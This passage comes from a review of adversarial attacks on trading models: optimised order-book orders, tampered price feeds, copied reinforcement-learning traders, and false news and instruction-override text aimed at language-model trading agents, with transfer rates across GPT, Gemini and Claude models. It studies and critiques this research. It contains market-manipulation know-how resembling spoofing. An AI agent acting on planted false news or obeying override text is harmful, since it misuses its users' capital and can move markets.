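The order also affects later snapshots. The simulation counts it in every snapshot that includes its price until a trade takes place at that price, then treats it as filled and removes it. An order that waits five seconds therefore changes 500 of the 6,000 numbers. Goldblum and colleagues wrote this rule as a function with usable gradients, so the search for adversarial orders accounts for how long each one stays on the book.

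They considered three ways to limit the attacker. The first was cost, the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute. It averaged less than $1 per attack, because trades were infrequent at this timescale and prices rose about as much as they fell. The second was the size of the attacker's orders relative to all the shares on the book. They chose the third, the capital needed to fill every order, and capped it at $100,000. The table shows the accuracy of the Ford models.

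| Model | No attack | Random orders | Attack with full access | Average capital for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.66% | 34.39% | 16.66% | $26,808 |
| Neural network | 36.56% | 33.12% | 7.22% | $24,055 |
| LSTM | 36.40% | 35.54% | 21.76% | $10,340 |

Random orders reduced the neural network's accuracy to no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three classes. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise but not to cleverly placed orders, which overstates their robustness to noise. However, these random orders were worth over $2 million, many times more than the attack needed.

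The attack hardly worked on Nvidia, where it lowered the neural network's accuracy by 8.09 points and the LSTM's by 1.55. An Nvidia share cost about $180 at the time and a Ford share about $9, so $100,000 would buy roughly 550 Nvidia shares or 11,000 Ford shares. The attacker can only add whole shares, so it cannot make fine adjustments to Nvidia's average.

No real trader could carry out these attacks, since they require the model's parameters, the correct answer and the whole minute of data in advance. The researchers therefore built universal perturbations, each a fixed sequence of orders meant to push any minute of data towards one chosen prediction. They used past data to compute one on the linear model and one on the neural network, then tested both on later days. The table shows how often the orders changed a model's prediction to the chosen one, counting only Ford inputs that the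 model had classified correctly.

| Target | Orders built on the linear model | Orders built on the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Neural network | 23.75% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The added orders made up only about 1% of the shares on the order book. The LSTM resisted the direct attack best, but it was the easiest to fool with orders built on other models. Goldblum and colleagues attributed this to gradient masking, the same weakness that made defensive distillation fail.

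These surrogates are independent, but they used the same stock, size-weighted average and ten-second horizon as their targets. An outsider would have to guess all of these for a real firm.

### Tampering with the price feed

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) instead let the attacker change prices on their way to the model. The attacker is either a dishonest broker or a hacker who has broken into a broker's systems or the connection to a trader. This avoids the risk of unwanted trades, but it requires a break-in or a position of trust.

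The trading models used minute-by-minute prices of S&P 500 companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Each input covered 25 minutes, condensed into 17 features such as recent trends and price variability. Three models predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later: a plain neural network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network with LSTM layers. They were right 65.6% to 68.3% of the time on later data.

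For each model and stock, the researchers computed one perturbation from 120 samples taken over three days in January 2018. They intended it to make the model predict a rise whatever the market did, and tested it on data from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 3.6 cents for a group of stocks priced around $141.

When the attacker had full access to the model, the perturbation produced the chosen prediction more than 92% of the time on average for five large companies. The test data contained equal numbers of rises and falls, and the published figures imply that the models predicted a rise about half the time before the attack. The attack therefore changed a little over 40% of predictions. Random perturbations of the same size changed 16% to 18% of predictions, but in both directions, so the share of predicted rises stayed almost the same.

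The perturbations worked just as well on models they were not built for. For IBM and Apple, the success rate across all pairs of different models ranged from 93.16% to 95.04%, so a student could improve very little on an independent surrogate.

The likely reason, according to Nehemya and colleagues, is that all three models received the same 17 features from the same code, so they shared whatever weakness that code introduced. The models had also been trained on the same data. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work against a firm that computes different features, which is the case an outside attacker would usually face.

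The attack was weakest in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. A perturbation computed from calm days was less effective that week at making the models predict a rise.

Defences did poorly even though the defender knew the exact perturbation. One detector missed most of the altered data, and another raised many false alarms. Retraining on data that was 40% adversarial lowered the attack's success rate to around 70%, but cut accuracy on ordinary data from almost 70% to just under 60%. Buying the same price data from several brokers and comparing it is simpler and would expose a tampered feed, but it would not help against an attacker who places orders on the exchange, because every broker reports those orders accurately.

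### Copying a trader by watching it

An attacker who can't query a trading model might still be able to observe its actions. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained a copy to imitate the actions of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, and used the copy to attack the original. Their work wasn't about trading, but Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) describe the same threat to trading agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*. They argue that an outsider with enough examples of market conditions and the agent's responses could reconstruct its strategy.

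Piazza, Faghan and colleagues presented another version of that paper, under the same title, which adds a passive attack to the two active ones. In their survey *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that attacks built on copies of agents transferred to the originals and significantly lowered their performance, even when the copies had learned from imperfect or interrupted demonstrations. The survey is weak evidence for a claim this important because it gives no transfer rate, mentions no comparison with an independently trained agent, and credits Goldblum's paper to someone called Battista.

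Imitating a trading model is harder in real markets than in these experiments. The attacker has to know which trades belong to the target. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) uses Nasdaq records that give each order's type, price, size, time and identification number, but the paper's description of them mentions no field for the trader's name. Even a complete list of one firm's trades would reveal its model's predictions only indirectly, because the firm's rules on cost and risk also affect when it trades. The attacker would also have to guess what data the model was receiving at the time.

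In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) attacked trading agents without training a copy of them. They trained an adversary to trade in the same simulated market as its victim and learn which trades led the victim into bad decisions. On average over three market set-ups, the adversary reduced the profits of a basic agent by 139.4% (a net loss), those of a more elaborate agent by 93.7%, and those of an industrial partner's software by 85.5%.

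The paper describes the adversary as seeing only the market and the victim's chosen actions, and it states that such actions are public on many platforms. But the adversary's reward includes the change in the victim's action probabilities, which no exchange publishes. The adversary also needed repeated practice against the victim itself. In a real market, each attempt would cost money, and the victim's owner might notice the attack.

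### What the simulations leave out

All of these results come from simulations. Goldblum and colleagues replayed historical data, so the other traders don't react to the attacker's orders. In reality, some would react within a fraction of a second, and their orders would change the data the target receives.

Ataiefard and Hemmati used a simulator called ABIDES, whose artificial traders do react. They chose it because it resembles real markets, but Bismuth and colleagues write that it is hard to make such simulators match the fine structure of real order flow. Newer simulators are trained on real orders, but their output also drifts from real order flow. In one that Bismuth's group trained on Google's stock, the gap between simulated and real order flow grew 3.1-fold over 500 messages, and further training reduced the increase to 2.3-fold. That stock has recently generated about six million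 messages a day, so 500 messages cover roughly two seconds of trading, while Goldblum's attack needs a minute.

An attacker could also lose more than the average cost of less than $1. That average excludes transaction fees, and it can be near zero even when individual attacks produce large gains or losses. If some orders are still open when the minute ends, the attacker must cancel them or risk buying unwanted shares.

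Speed is another difficulty. Nehemya and colleagues argue that Goldblum's method suits only thinly traded stocks, because in a busy market the order book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders arrive. Yet Nvidia, which had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume, was the hardest of Goldblum's three stocks to attack. If both points hold, the method works only for cheap, thinly traded stocks.

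Both 2020 studies also tested separate stretches of data, with the perturbation correctly aligned to each one. A live model predicts every few moments, each time on a window that has moved forward slightly. A perturbation aligned with one window may be misaligned with the next, and an outsider doesn't know when the target makes its predictions.

The law is a further obstacle. The US banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Spoofing is placing orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them. Goldblum and colleagues noticed that their optimised orders resembled spoofing, although they had not programmed the attack to imitate it. They warn that regulators may find such orders harder to detect than a human spoofer's. Altering a broker's data feed would generally be a crime as well.

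There seems to be no documented case of anyone using a surrogate to mislead a firm's trading model, though such an attack might go unnoticed because small changes can pass for routine data errors. False information has moved markets without a surrogate. In the best-known case, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

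### Agents that read the news

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recall that hoax because trading agents built on language models now read news and act on it without human review. Some retail brokers, including Robinhood, already let customers connect these agents to their accounts. An attacker can reach such an agent with a public post, without placing an order or breaking into a feed.

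The researchers tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on roughly 10,000 decisions about 15 American stocks. False news changed its decision 62% of the time, while text meant to override its instructions changed it 14% of the time. Two short false reports changed the decision on every stock in every trial. When the researchers removed signs of credibility from one of these reports but left the claim intact, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Without false news, the agent's decisions never changed in 150 repeated runs, so chance doesn't explain these results.

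Wang and Saxena's experiment has the same structure as a transfer attack, although they computed no gradients. They tested the 12 false stories about market events that worked best on the GPT-4o-mini agent on other models, so that agent served as an independent surrogate. They either marked the stories as adversarial or mixed them into the news as ordinary headlines.

| Model | Decisions changed, marked as adversarial | Decisions changed, ordinary headline |
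|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

The stories worked at least as well on two of the other models as on the one used to select them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune until the researchers removed the marking and moved the story to the top of the news. Each figure covers only three stocks, and any changed decision counts as a success, even if it wouldn't profit the attacker.

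Using a larger model helped only partly. In a separate test with five strong attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time and GPT-4o 44%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 was over a year old by then, so the result may not hold for newer models. A model can detect a false indicator that contradicts the prices it was given, but it needs another source to check a made-up report of an arrest.

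Splitting the work among several agents had mixed results. False news changed 9% of decisions when analysts reported separately to one trader, and 74.5% when the agents debated. According to Wang and Saxena, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), which also tested attacks on teams of trading agents, concludes that no arrangement is inherently robust.

An attacker can control a trading agent's decisions without making money from them. In a replay of two months of prices, each optimistic false story led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. The victims of a sustained campaign of such stories ended up $1,309 better off on average than without it, mainly because one of the six stocks rose strongly. To profit, an attacker would need to trade alongside the victims, using capital that the attacker in the study doesn't have.

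### When many firms share a weakness

A universal perturbation that fools several models could push many traders in the same direction at once. Nehemya and colleagues worry about this because few trading programs are publicly available, so inexperienced traders may use similar ones. Their results suggest that using different networks offers little protection if traders prepare the data with the same code. Language-model agents could be vulnerable in the same way if many of them use a few companies' models and read the same news.

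*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a review of academic trading schemes, notes that an executed order settles before any human review. A shared mistake could therefore do lasting harm even if someone finds it within minutes.

Trading firms keep their models secret, so it is unknown how similar they are. Large firms that build their own features and use their own data may have less in common than the models in these experiments. Wang and Saxena estimate the combined effect on language-model agents by multiplying $16,000 by the number of agents reading a false story. This assumes that all the agents react alike, but Wang and Saxena's own tests suggest that they don't. A set of fake market indicators changed the decision 91% of the time when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy. False stories changed no decisions by agents that already owned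 the stock, because those agents planned to sell it anyway. Traders with different holdings would therefore respond differently to the same story, even if they all used the same model.
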